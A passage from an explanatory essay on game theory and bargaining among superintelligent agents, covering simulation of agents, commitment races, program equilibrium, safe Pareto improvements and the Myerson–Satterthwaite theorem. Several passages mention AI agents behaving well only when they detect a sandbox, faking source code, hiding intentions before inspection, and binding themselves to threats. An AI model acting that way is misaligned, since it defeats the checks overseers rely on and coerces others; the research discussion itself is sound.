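Alice is willing to do either only when these are equal, so 100d = 7 and Bobble defects 7 percent of the time. Now let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates, whether or not she simulates. If it defects, it gets 150 when she doesn't simulate and nothing when she does. It is willing to do either when 150(1 − s) = 25, so s = 5/6. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000.

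Alice doesn't simulate more often when simulation is cheaper. At a price of $1,000, she still simulates five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble from always stealing. But the agent now defects only 1 percent of the time, and Alice's average gain rises to $23,750. If simulation costs $20,000, her gain falls to zero, and above that price she won't take part. The old outcome also remains possible at any price. If simulation costs $7,000 and Alice expects the agent to defect at least 72 percent of the time, she will refuse the offer without simulating.

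Here Bobble benefits from being predictable. If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it, and Bobble would in effect move first, like the predicted driver in Chicken. That driver uses the position to force a concession, while Bobble can use it only to show that it is trustworthy.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases involving ties, cheap simulation makes a better outcome possible for both sides whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games it can help only one of them, or neither. The table gives the payoffs without simulation and those that free simulation makes possible:

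| Game | Simulator | Simulated player |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble, in thousands of dollars | from 0 to 25 | from 0 to 25 |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | from −0.8 to 1 | from 0.8 to −1 |
| Commitment game | from 2 to 1 | from 1 to 2 |
| Startup with a password | from 100 to no deal | from 100 to no deal |

In the guessing game, the simulator wins 1 from the other player if their numbers match and otherwise loses 1. The game is zero-sum, and in zero-sum games simulation can never help the simulated player or hurt the simulator.

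In the commitment game, the simulated player chooses between L and R, and does better with L whatever the simulator does. The simulator can therefore expect L without simulating, and gets 2 while the other player gets 1. If the simulator is able to simulate the choice first, the other player can choose R, because the simulator's best reply to R gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Being able to simulate can thus leave the simulator worse off, even though simulating is free and voluntary.

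Simulation can destroy trust. In the startup example, two people can start a business worth 100 to each, and one of them would protect her share with a four-letter password. Her partner wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail. But if he could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She knows this and would refuse to start the business, so both would prefer simulation to be impossible.

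Predicting the other side can help even a player who becomes the follower as a result. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different cafés. Each gets 2 at their favourite, 1 at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, they often miss each other and average only 2/3 each. If one of them can predict the other, they always meet at the other's favourite, and the predictor gets 1. The predictor would have done better still, getting 2, if both had expected the other person to give in from the start. As Kovařík and colleagues point out, the effect of prediction in such games depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

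### When the other side rolls dice

In these games, simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, even if that player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so a simulator learns the probability of each action but not which one the other player will take. In rock-paper-scissors, knowing the probabilities doesn't help against a robot that plays all three moves equally often.

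It also makes cooperation harder. In their version of the trust game, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses the $100,000 to Bob. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. If he instead sent one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, Alice would still trust it after seeing its probabilities. He can keep lowering the rate to five times in six, or about 83 percent, where trusting the robot gains Alice nothing on average. To recover the $2,000 she spent on simulation, she would need a robot that cooperates 85 percent of the time. But she has already spent that money when she decides whether to trust the robot, so it doesn't affect her decision, and Bob has no reason to stop at 85. Alice can see in advance that she would lose money by simulating, so she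 doesn't. Without simulation she can't trust Bob, and she walks away. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't make both sides better off in any game where the robot sees Alice's choice before acting.

Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially. Suppose that with partial trust, each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but Alice loses only $25,000 if it defects. Bob would like her to trust the robot fully, but she will do so only if it cooperates at least 88 percent of the time. At that level she expects to gain about $5,900 before paying for the simulation. About 8 percent of the time, Bob will still send a robot that always defects, and Alice will sometimes trust partially without checking. Both make a profit on average.

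Random choice can also make simulation safer. Someone who learns that a partner picks her password at random still doesn't know the password. So when privacy makes cooperation possible, both sides can be better off if one learns the other's probabilities rather than its exact choice.

All these results assume that the simulation is accurate and that only one player can use it. Bobble might give Alice fake source code, or change the agent after she has tested it. The agent might also recognize the sandbox and behave well only there. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to prevent as AI agents grow more capable. People may then find it hardest to simulate the systems they most want to check. A superintelligence trying to simulate people has a different problem, because people have no source code to share.

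### How far ahead can anyone see?

Some things may be impossible to predict, however intelligent the predictor is. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) base their argument on chaos, where small uncertainties about a system grow exponentially over time. Weather is the best-known example, and they write that detailed forecasts for more than about 10 days ahead do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

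Better measurements help surprisingly little. Let e be the initial error and E the largest error a forecast can have and still be useful. If the error grows at a rate r, the forecast is useful for a time

t = (1/r) × ln(E/e)

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the forecast. If the error doubled every day, measurements a million times as precise would extend the forecast by only 20 days. Every instrument also has some error, and quantum physics rules out perfect knowledge at the scale of atoms. So a superintelligence could still lack the data it needs, even if it did the calculations perfectly.

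It is less clear how much this matters for predicting people. Heninger and Johnson report that individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. It remains an open question whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny uncertainties into different decisions. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control someone precisely over a long time.

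A negotiator may not need such precision. Chaos often leaves averages predictable, and averages can be enough to win. Someone who always plays paper against an opponent who favours rock will win more rounds than they lose, even if no single move is predictable. Most bargaining also depends on a few simple questions, such as whether the other side will accept an offer, and people often answer these in predictable ways. Chaos is a much stronger objection to plans that depend on a long chain of exact human reactions, because each unexpected reaction changes the situation in which the next one takes place.

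People, unlike the weather, can also change their behaviour when they know someone is predicting them. *Rationality, strategic uncertainty, and belief diversity in non‐cooperative games* describes results by the economist John Nachbar about two players who meet repeatedly. Nachbar showed that in many games, no set of beliefs allows each player to predict the other correctly, take a wide range of possible strategies seriously, and act rationally on its beliefs. A simple illustration is matching pennies, in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If the first player could correctly predict that the second would show heads, the second, reasoning equally well, would see this and show tails.

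The result applies to players who are all trying to predict one another. A superintelligence could avoid the problem with people who act from habit and don't think about being predicted. It would have a harder time once they started thinking about what it expected them to do.

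## Does the power to commit favour the smarter side?

A driver who can foresee the other's move loses at Chicken because the other driver can count on a swerve. Foresight would do no harm to a driver who had thrown out the steering wheel and couldn't swerve. Schelling put this ability to bind oneself at the centre of his account of bargaining, writing that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling (1993) recalls hitting on the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

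The simplest setting is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a split of $10 in whole dollars, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money prefers $1 to nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $9. Now suppose the responder can visibly bind itself, before the offer, to refuse anything below $9. The proposer's best response is to offer $9 and keep $1. The commitment shifts $8 from the proposer to the responder without making either player smarter.

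People have a weak form of the ability to commit without trying. According to *Ultimatum Game*, experimental subjects almost always accept $5 and refuse lower offers more often as the offers shrink. A proposer who expects the other player to refuse $1 out of indignation has to offer more.

Schelling's examples of who can bind themselves have little to do with intelligence. He imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If each side knows the other's limit, the first to attach the words to an offer wins. If the words bind only the members of one sect, only they can make final offers. A man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. American diplomats have a firm position when Congress has fixed their terms and won't meet again in time to change them. An insurance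 company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to maintain with later claimants.

Such commitments can be cancelled. Schelling's house buyer bet a third party $5,000 that he wouldn't pay more than $16,000. The seller could find the third party and offer a small sum to release the buyer, so the bet holds only if the third party is hard to reach. Two commitments can also conflict. If the buyer and seller bargain by letter, and an offer becomes binding when its writer signs it, the buyer may sign for $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post, and there is no sale. Schelling thinks the advantage may go to a party known to be unable to receive messages, since the other side's commitment can't deter someone who never learns of it.

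### A race to commit before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how a similar collision could happen between advanced AI systems. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the choice arose. In the ultimatum game, such a responder takes $1 even from a proposer who rigged the game. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Among such agents, whoever commits first can dictate terms to whoever commits later.

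Whatever the order in time, an agent moves second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, and it can learn by reasoning as well as by watching. Suppose a responder works out that its opponent has committed to keeping $9 of $10. Its best response is then to accept $1, but it would have done better to commit to a demand of its own before thinking that far. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while it knows little about the world and the other agents, although as a group they would gain by thinking first. Becoming more intelligent later may not help, because the agent is still bound by what it decided when it was less intelligent.

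In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve, after a little thought, to resist bullies and punish them heavily. The first regards any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as bullying. That solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The second uses Nash's bargaining solution instead. The two formulas often agree, but suppose the systems have 100 units of energy to share and the second can use no more than 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first twice as much as the second, about 67 to 33, because the first could hope for 100 at most and the second for 50. If the first demands 67 and the second demands 50, each will see the other as a bully, which it has already committed to fight.

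People make brutal threats and fight destructive wars too, but less often than this argument might suggest. One reason is that they can't make lifelong commitments on a whim. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but she had no way of binding herself to the threat. To bind itself, an AI system might only need to alter its own code. Kokotajlo adds that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and may care less about their reputation. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and isn't certain the problem is a big one.

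### Refusing by lottery

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. He was especially suspicious of reasoning that ends with the computationally weaker agent winning. His own policy for the $10 game is to refuse unfair offers just often enough that the proposer does no better than with a fair one.

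Suppose the responder thinks $5 is fair and gets an offer of $4. The proposer would keep $6. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer averages 6p dollars, which is less than 5 whenever p is less than 5/6. So the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes Yudkowsky's reason for not refusing more often, which is that a low offer may be an honest mistake. Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applies the same rule to other offers and other games. For the $10 split it works out like this:

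| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of acceptance, just under | Responder's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 5/6, or 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7, or 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8, or 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9, or 56% | $0.56 |

The proposer averages just under $5 in every row but would get exactly $5 by making a fair offer. Refusing every offer below $5 would deter low offers just as well, but the responder would then get nothing from proposers who made them anyway.

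The responder looks only at the offer and ignores how the proposer came to make it. A proposer that has irrevocably committed to offering $4 still averages a little less than $5, so it gains nothing by committing first. The policy deters only proposers that know or suspect the responder follows it.

An older idea is never to give in to threats. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined it in 1984 with a story about two people on a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave gets free by becoming someone who ignores all threats and making this clear. Then the man with the bomb briefly forgets this and threatens to set it off unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, the man carries out his threat, and both die.

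A lottery makes this kind of accident rarer. Samin works through a game of Chicken in which the fair outcome is worth 2 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, the policy is to swerve 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the fair outcome. The policy requires a smaller chance of a crash when the crash is worse. If a crash were worth −10,000, swerving about 99.97 percent of the time would be enough.

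The policy works less well when the proposer can make a better offer after each refusal and the responder treats every offer separately. Suppose the proposer starts at $1 and goes up a dollar at a time. It loses very little from a refusal, because it can make the next offer. On average, the proposer ends up with about $8.33 and the responder with $1.67. Samin suggests refusing all early offers outright and keeping the lottery for one that is clearly final. But a proposer may also raise its offer because its alternatives turned out worse than it expected, and the responder can't always tell this from a tactic.

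The responder must also tell threats from plain facts. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder that has rolled into the road. Samin's policy is to swerve for natural boulders, but not for one that somebody put there to make drivers swerve. This gives a threatener a reason to make its threats look like natural events, and a more intelligent threatener would probably be better at it.

### Would superintelligences agree on what is fair?

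Kokotajlo accepted most of Yudkowsky's reply. He doesn't count an agent that turns down $4 when the alternative is nothing as a consequentialist, and he agrees that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well. He is less sure about the systems people will build. The standard accounts of rational choice are consequentialist, and a young AI system might adopt them, then make commitments before it could think of anything better. He expects AI systems to end up better at this than people are, but he isn't sure enough to stop working on the problem.

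Either side can use the lottery, however unreasonable its idea of fairness. Suppose Alice thinks an even split is fair and Bob thinks he deserves $7. If Bob offers her $3, she accepts just under 5/7 of the time. If she offers him $5, he accepts just under 3/5 of the time, so she averages less than the $3 he considers her fair share. Each gives the other a reason to change standards. If neither does, they lose the $10 about 29 percent of the time when Bob makes the offer and about 40 percent when Alice does. Yudkowsky's policy deters an opponent who adapts to it, but not one who holds out for Alice to adapt, and Bob may be holding out for the same reason she is.

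Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, examines the hope that superintelligences will escape the race by being updateless. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best given its initial beliefs and keeps to it whatever it learns later. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $100. On tails, they pay it $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads and cares only about consequences keeps its $100. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 1/2 × 1,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $450. Such an agent could also keep to a policy of refusing low offers without any outside device to enforce it.

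An agent that commits to a policy still has to decide how much to learn first. If it commits early, it knows little about the others, and a mistaken belief that most of them will back down can lead it to commit to aggression. If it learns more first, it may find out what the others have committed to, and they may be counting on that. It can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then choosing what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned. Soto doesn't expect intelligence to remove the trade-off, because a superintelligence that knows more game theory faces others that also know more and are therefore harder to understand. He considers it unlikely, below 50 percent, that most superintelligences will converge on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

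One proposed solution was found to be flawed within a week. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argues that nobody needs to hurry to commit. Each side can avoid looking at the other until it has worked out a careful commitment, and the commitments can limit the damage if they clash. In its example, two sides sharing a pie each commit to taking 51 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The shares settle at 47 percent, because 49 − (51 − 47)/2 = 47. The two demands exceeded the pie by 2 points, and the sides lose 6 points between them instead of the whole pie.

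On 13 April the author gave the plan a 75 percent chance of working, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent can improve on the plan by making an exception for opponents that made themselves immovable before knowing about the exception, and giving way to them. This avoids some fights without encouraging anyone to become immovable, since those opponents didn't know that it would work. But it also means that an agent benefits from making itself immovable, provided it does so without knowing why. The author still thinks the plan could stop small clashes from escalating. If the flaw is real, though, a simple agent that commits without much thought can beat a sophisticated one, which is the conclusion Yudkowsky found hard to believe.

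### Programs that read each other

All of this takes for granted that agents can bind themselves and show that they have done so. Software offers one way. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player hands in a computer program that will choose the move. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that other programs can read. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore hand in this program:

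*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of the program get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining copy defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, and the players cooperate even though they play only once. They don't need trust, a reputation or much intelligence, because comparing two texts is very easy for a computer.

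Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out that any pair of fixed moves that is an equilibrium of the original game remains one when programs make the moves. Tennenholtz proved much more broadly that some set of programs can produce any combination of strategies in equilibrium, including random ones, as long as each player gets at least as much as it still could if the others did their best to minimize its payoff.

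For example, both players could submit the same program, which checks whether the two texts are identical. If they are, the first player cooperates or defects on a coin toss and the second player cooperates. If they aren't, the program defects. The first player averages 2.5 and the second averages 1. Repeated play allows the same lopsided result, but here the players reach it in a single round.

Readable code thus solves the problem of trust but not the problem of how to divide the gains. Two players who split $10 through programs still have to settle on which programs to use, and a split of $9 and $1 is as much an equilibrium as $5 each.

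The identical-copy program is also brittle, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), since two programs with the same purpose will fail to cooperate if one has an extra space. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their simplest program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem of mathematical logic shows that two such programs find the proof despite the apparent circularity, even if their texts differ.

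Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to get cooperation without proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent would do against it and does the same. If the opponent also simulates, each simulation may contain another, but the chance of cooperating outright eventually ends the chain. Against this program, an opponent that always defects averages 1 + 2ε, while one that always cooperates gets 2, so cooperating is better as long as ε is less than 1/2. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (2025) shows that programs of this kind can't reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

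Language models can already play such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes experiments in which they play the prisoner's dilemma, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* summarises work of this kind as showing both cooperation and deception.

### Commitments made in stages

Tennenholtz's players hand in complete programs at the same moment. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, drops both assumptions. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, will eventually bargain over some resource, each through a program that takes account of the other's. Before that, each can do one of three things at any time:

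- bind itself to some restriction on the program it will use, and try to let the other know
- open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments
- prepare, by thinking or by developing better means of commitment.

The bargaining starts once each side knows which program the other has chosen. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. If not, each side does what its program specifies for that case, which may be to walk away or to fight.

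A partial commitment lets an agent secure something early without deciding everything before it knows enough. Alice might commit to never taking less than half and leave the rest open until she knows more. She could also hand over her later decisions to a successor system. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, her program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Being flexible would leave Bob with nothing against this program, and being rigid would get him at most half.

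A commitment can influence only someone who finds out about it, so communication channels matter. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but can't yet prove that she will use it. Bob could commit to a high demand in the meantime, but this helps him only if she hears of it and adjusts. She can show him that it won't work by closing her channel, which puts her in the position of Schelling's bargainer who can't receive messages. But Bob can close his channel too, and then each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

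For this reason DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. They may be wrong about each other until it is too late to change. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource, and neither can verify the other's move until both demands are final. Each AI may prefer not to include an exception for cases where the other side has made an incompatible commitment, because an opponent who saw the exception would have a reason to demand more.

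DiGiovanni deliberately keeps the model narrow. He assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, and he leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. Within those limits, the agents' own decisions determine who moves first and what each side knows. In standard theory, these are part of the game form, fixed before anyone plays.

### Making failure less costly

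If two agents can't agree on what is fair, they might still agree to fight less destructively. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, a concept that Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that does this no matter which strategies they would otherwise have used.

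In one of the Center's examples, agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A's program demands a 50 percent share, while B's demands 80 percent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

Now suppose each agent adds a clause to its program that applies only if the other program has one too. If the negotiation fails, each agent proposes that both sides try to take over by ordinary means, without doomsday devices, and if the two proposals match, they do that instead. Both are better off than they would be without the clause, and neither has changed its demand or conceded that the other's was fair.

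However, a milder failure can tempt the parties to ask for more. Suppose B is sure to get 50 if it asks for half, and gets 80 if it demands 80 and A gives in. If failure is worth −100 to B, the larger demand is worth making only when the chance that A gives in is more than 5/6. If failure is an ordinary struggle worth 20 to B, the chance only has to be more than 1/2. A would then have good reason to reject the clause.

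B can reassure A with a program that makes the same demand whether or not A's program includes the clause. That may not be enough, since B could have written a higher demand into the program because it expected the clause. Researchers at the Center haven't settled whether an agent must rule this out. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each side prefers to take part, and neither ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. Their proof also requires that the agents commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances.

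The Center expects advanced AI systems to adopt such arrangements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. A hasty early commitment or a well-meant safety rule could rule them out. Some of these arrangements require an AI to change its goals slightly. If its developers had forbidden this without human approval, and a war had left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt those arrangements.

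### Intelligence or readable code?

Whether a commitment is credible depends on what the other side can check. A program of one or two lines can therefore make a credible commitment even where a brilliant mind that nobody can read may be unable to. A superintelligence that runs as software has an advantage here over a person, because a person has no source code to show.

The size of the advantage depends on the kind of software. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) points out that much of the early theory was about imagined AI systems with compact, elegant designs, whereas the systems people actually build are large neural networks. Someone with a complete copy of a network can confirm that it is identical to another network, and can run it to see what it does in a given situation. But the numbers inside it don't reveal in any obvious way what it would do in a situation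 nobody has tried. Humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to dealing with each other, so they may even be better than separately trained AI systems at making themselves credible to one another.

Greater intelligence makes it easier both to check commitments and to fake them. More capable systems may learn to read each other's networks, or redesign themselves to be easier to read if that brings better deals. They are also better at hiding their intentions, or at secretly arranging their surroundings before they open themselves to inspection. These effects may roughly cancel out when the two sides are about equally capable. If one side is far more capable, the weaker side can't be sure it has checked properly, and the stronger side may be unable to get anyone to believe even its sincere promises. A system that can bind itself by editing its code can usually free itself the same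 way, so it also has to show that nobody can edit the code later.

That last guarantee usually has to come from outside the parties. Schelling's buyer used an enforceable bet, and two AI systems could use a third party or hardware that neither controls. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers an arbitrator that several AI systems build together only to verify their commitments. It would be far more capable than any of them, but running it might cost more than the extra deals were worth. A person with access to courts and contracts already has a cheaper version. A party therefore makes its commitments verifiable mainly by being open to inspection and subject to enforcement it can't undo. Intelligence helps a party obtain both, but the weaker side may already have them, and a party that is easy to inspect is also easy for the other side to simulate.

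If verifying a commitment takes effort, someone who stands to gain from a deal will make that effort, while the target of a threat has a strong reason not to. A kidnapper also can't make a threat credible by signing an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. These differences should make cooperative commitments easier than extortion, except where the commitment device is so simple that anyone can see how it works. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a system that could launch a nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. Such a machine needs no intelligence to be credible, but it can't take account of anything its designers failed to foresee. The Soviet government also hardly mentioned the system to the people it was supposed to deter.

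## Why might very intelligent parties still fail to agree?

The agents in DiGiovanni's model have no private information, which makes their problem easier than most real ones. A buyer and a seller rarely know how far the other would move on price, and that alone can stop two perfectly rational parties from making a deal both would like.

### Two sealed prices

Suppose a seller owns an object and would sell it for any price above what it is worth to her. That amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The same is true of what the object is worth to the buyer, and the two amounts are independent. Each party knows its own amount but only the odds for the other's. A sale creates a gain whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

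Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple procedure for this kind of situation. Each party submits a sealed price. If the buyer's price is higher than the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

If the buyer and seller both named their true values, every worthwhile sale would go through. But a buyer who faces an honest seller does better by lying. Suppose the object is worth $60 to him. If he offers $60, he gets it 60 percent of the time at an average price of $45, for an average gain of 0.6 × 15 = $9. If he offers $40, he gets it only 40 percent of the time, but at an average price of $30, for an average gain of 0.4 × 30 = $12. He loses only the sales that would have earned him least. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than her cost.

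In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, each side allows for the other's exaggeration. The seller asks for two thirds of her cost plus $25, and the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus $8.33. With a cost of $30 and a value of $60, she asks for $45, he offers $48.33, and they trade at $46.67. With a cost of $40 and the same value, she asks for $51.67, he offers $48.33, and they don't trade, though a trade would have gained them $20 between them. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25.

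To find the average loss, count $100 as 1 and let g be the gap between value and cost. Gaps of size g occur with density 1 − g, so the average gain is

∫ g(1 − g) dg = 1/6 if they trade at every gap from 0 to 1,

∫ g(1 − g) dg = 9/64 if they trade only at gaps from 1/4 to 1.

The parties therefore realise 84 percent of the possible gains. The remaining 16 percent comes from many small missed deals.

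Two people too naive to exaggerate would do better. The table compares them with more calculating pairs, using the best reply to an honest seller, which is to offer two thirds of one's value:

| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | 100% |
| Only the buyer shades his price | $11.11 | $3.70 | 89% |
| Both shade their prices, in equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 | 84% |

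As in the prisoner's dilemma, one calculating party gains at the other's expense, and two of them do worse than two honest ones.

### Why no other procedure works

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no equilibrium of any bargaining game brings about all the worthwhile sales, as long as either party may refuse to take part and nobody outside pays them to trade. Even very clever parties therefore can't solve the problem by inventing a better procedure. In the example with uniform odds, no bargaining game does better than the 84 percent from the sealed prices.

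Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to cover every possible game at once. In an equilibrium of any haggling game, each party could instead tell its number to an assistant, who would then haggle exactly as that party would have. Neither party would gain by lying to its assistant, because a false number would only make the assistant haggle in a way the party could have chosen itself but didn't. So every equilibrium has an equivalent in which both parties report their numbers honestly, and it's enough to study these honest equilibria.

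Getting both parties to tell the truth takes outside money. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) illustrate this in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* with a procedure in which the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can improve its own price by lying, so both tell the truth. If the cost is $30 and the value is $60, the buyer pays $30 and the seller receives $60. Each gains $30, but the trade creates only $30 in total, so somebody else has to supply the other $30.

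Any other procedure that achieves all the worthwhile sales must give each party the same average payoff, apart from a fixed fee. A seller with a cost of $100 expects no gain from bargaining, so she wouldn't pay a fee to take part, and neither would a buyer with a value of $0. Nobody can identify such parties in advance to exempt them. An outsider would therefore have to contribute an average of $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average total gain from trade. A profit-seeking broker would arrange a sale only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least $50, which would halve the total gains.

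The parties could also bargain again after a failure. About 22 percent of the time, both sides can see from the sealed prices that they have just missed a worthwhile deal. Ausubel and colleagues point out that the 84 percent figure assumes they walk away anyway. If they expected another round, they would have less reason to make a good offer in this one. When bargaining takes time and both sides dislike waiting equally, the theorem still applies, and the loss can come as delay.

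### Does skill help at all?

The theorem already assumes that both parties reason without error, so better reasoning can't avoid its conclusion. Training in negotiation can even make agreement rarer. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent that learned to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach a deal with people more often than a model that imitated people did.

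More recent evidence is mixed. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading language models, each of which knew only its own price limit. Even the strongest model left some gains unrealised. But the most successful model, which opened aggressively and then made concessions, closed more deals than the others and got a larger share of the gains. The theorem caps the total gains, and a negotiator far below that cap can improve both its deal rate and its share. Some models also accepted prices that were worse for them than no deal, so private information can't explain all their failures.

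Predicting the other side's number, by contrast, removes that side's private information. Suppose a superintelligent buyer can work out the seller's cost and make her one final offer. It offers slightly more than her cost whenever the object is worth that much to it, so every worthwhile sale happens and the buyer takes nearly all the gain. But if the seller makes the final offer, the buyer's insight doesn't help. She still doesn't know what the object is worth to the buyer, so she asks for a price halfway between her cost and $100, and they realise only three quarters of the possible gains.

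The theorem has other exceptions, which have nothing to do with intelligence. If both sides know that a deal is possible, for example because the cost is always below $50 and the value always above it, they can trade at $50. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 works in that case, but it stops working if the cost and value have even a small chance of being any amount in between. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if how much an extra dollar matters to them depends on how rich they are.

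Competition also reduces the loss. Ausubel and colleagues report that with m buyers and m sellers in one market, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m², so ten times as many traders would reduce it by a factor of about a hundred. The problem is worst between two parties who have nobody else to deal with, but even then the loss is limited in many cases. According to McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, it is at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

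### The seller who knows too much

In the sealed-price game, the seller's information concerns only what the object is worth to her. When one side knows something that matters to both, the losses can be total. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) describes a problem that Samuelson and the psychologist Max Bazerman gave to experimental subjects. A buyer can make one offer for a company that is exploring for oil. Each share is worth between $0 and $100 to the present owner, with every amount equally likely, and 50 percent more to the buyer. The owner knows the result of the exploration, but the buyer doesn't. The owner will accept any offer that is at least what a share is worth to her.

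A buyer who offers $60 for a share loses an average of $15 when the owner accepts, even though the average share is worth $50 to the owner and $75 to the buyer. The owner accepts only if the share is worth $60 or less to her, and those shares are worth an average of $30 to her and $45 to the buyer. The buyer loses on average with any other offer B too, because the shares it can buy are worth an average of B/2 to the owner and 1.5 × B/2 = 3B/4 to the buyer. A buyer who understands this offers nothing, although every sale would create a gain.

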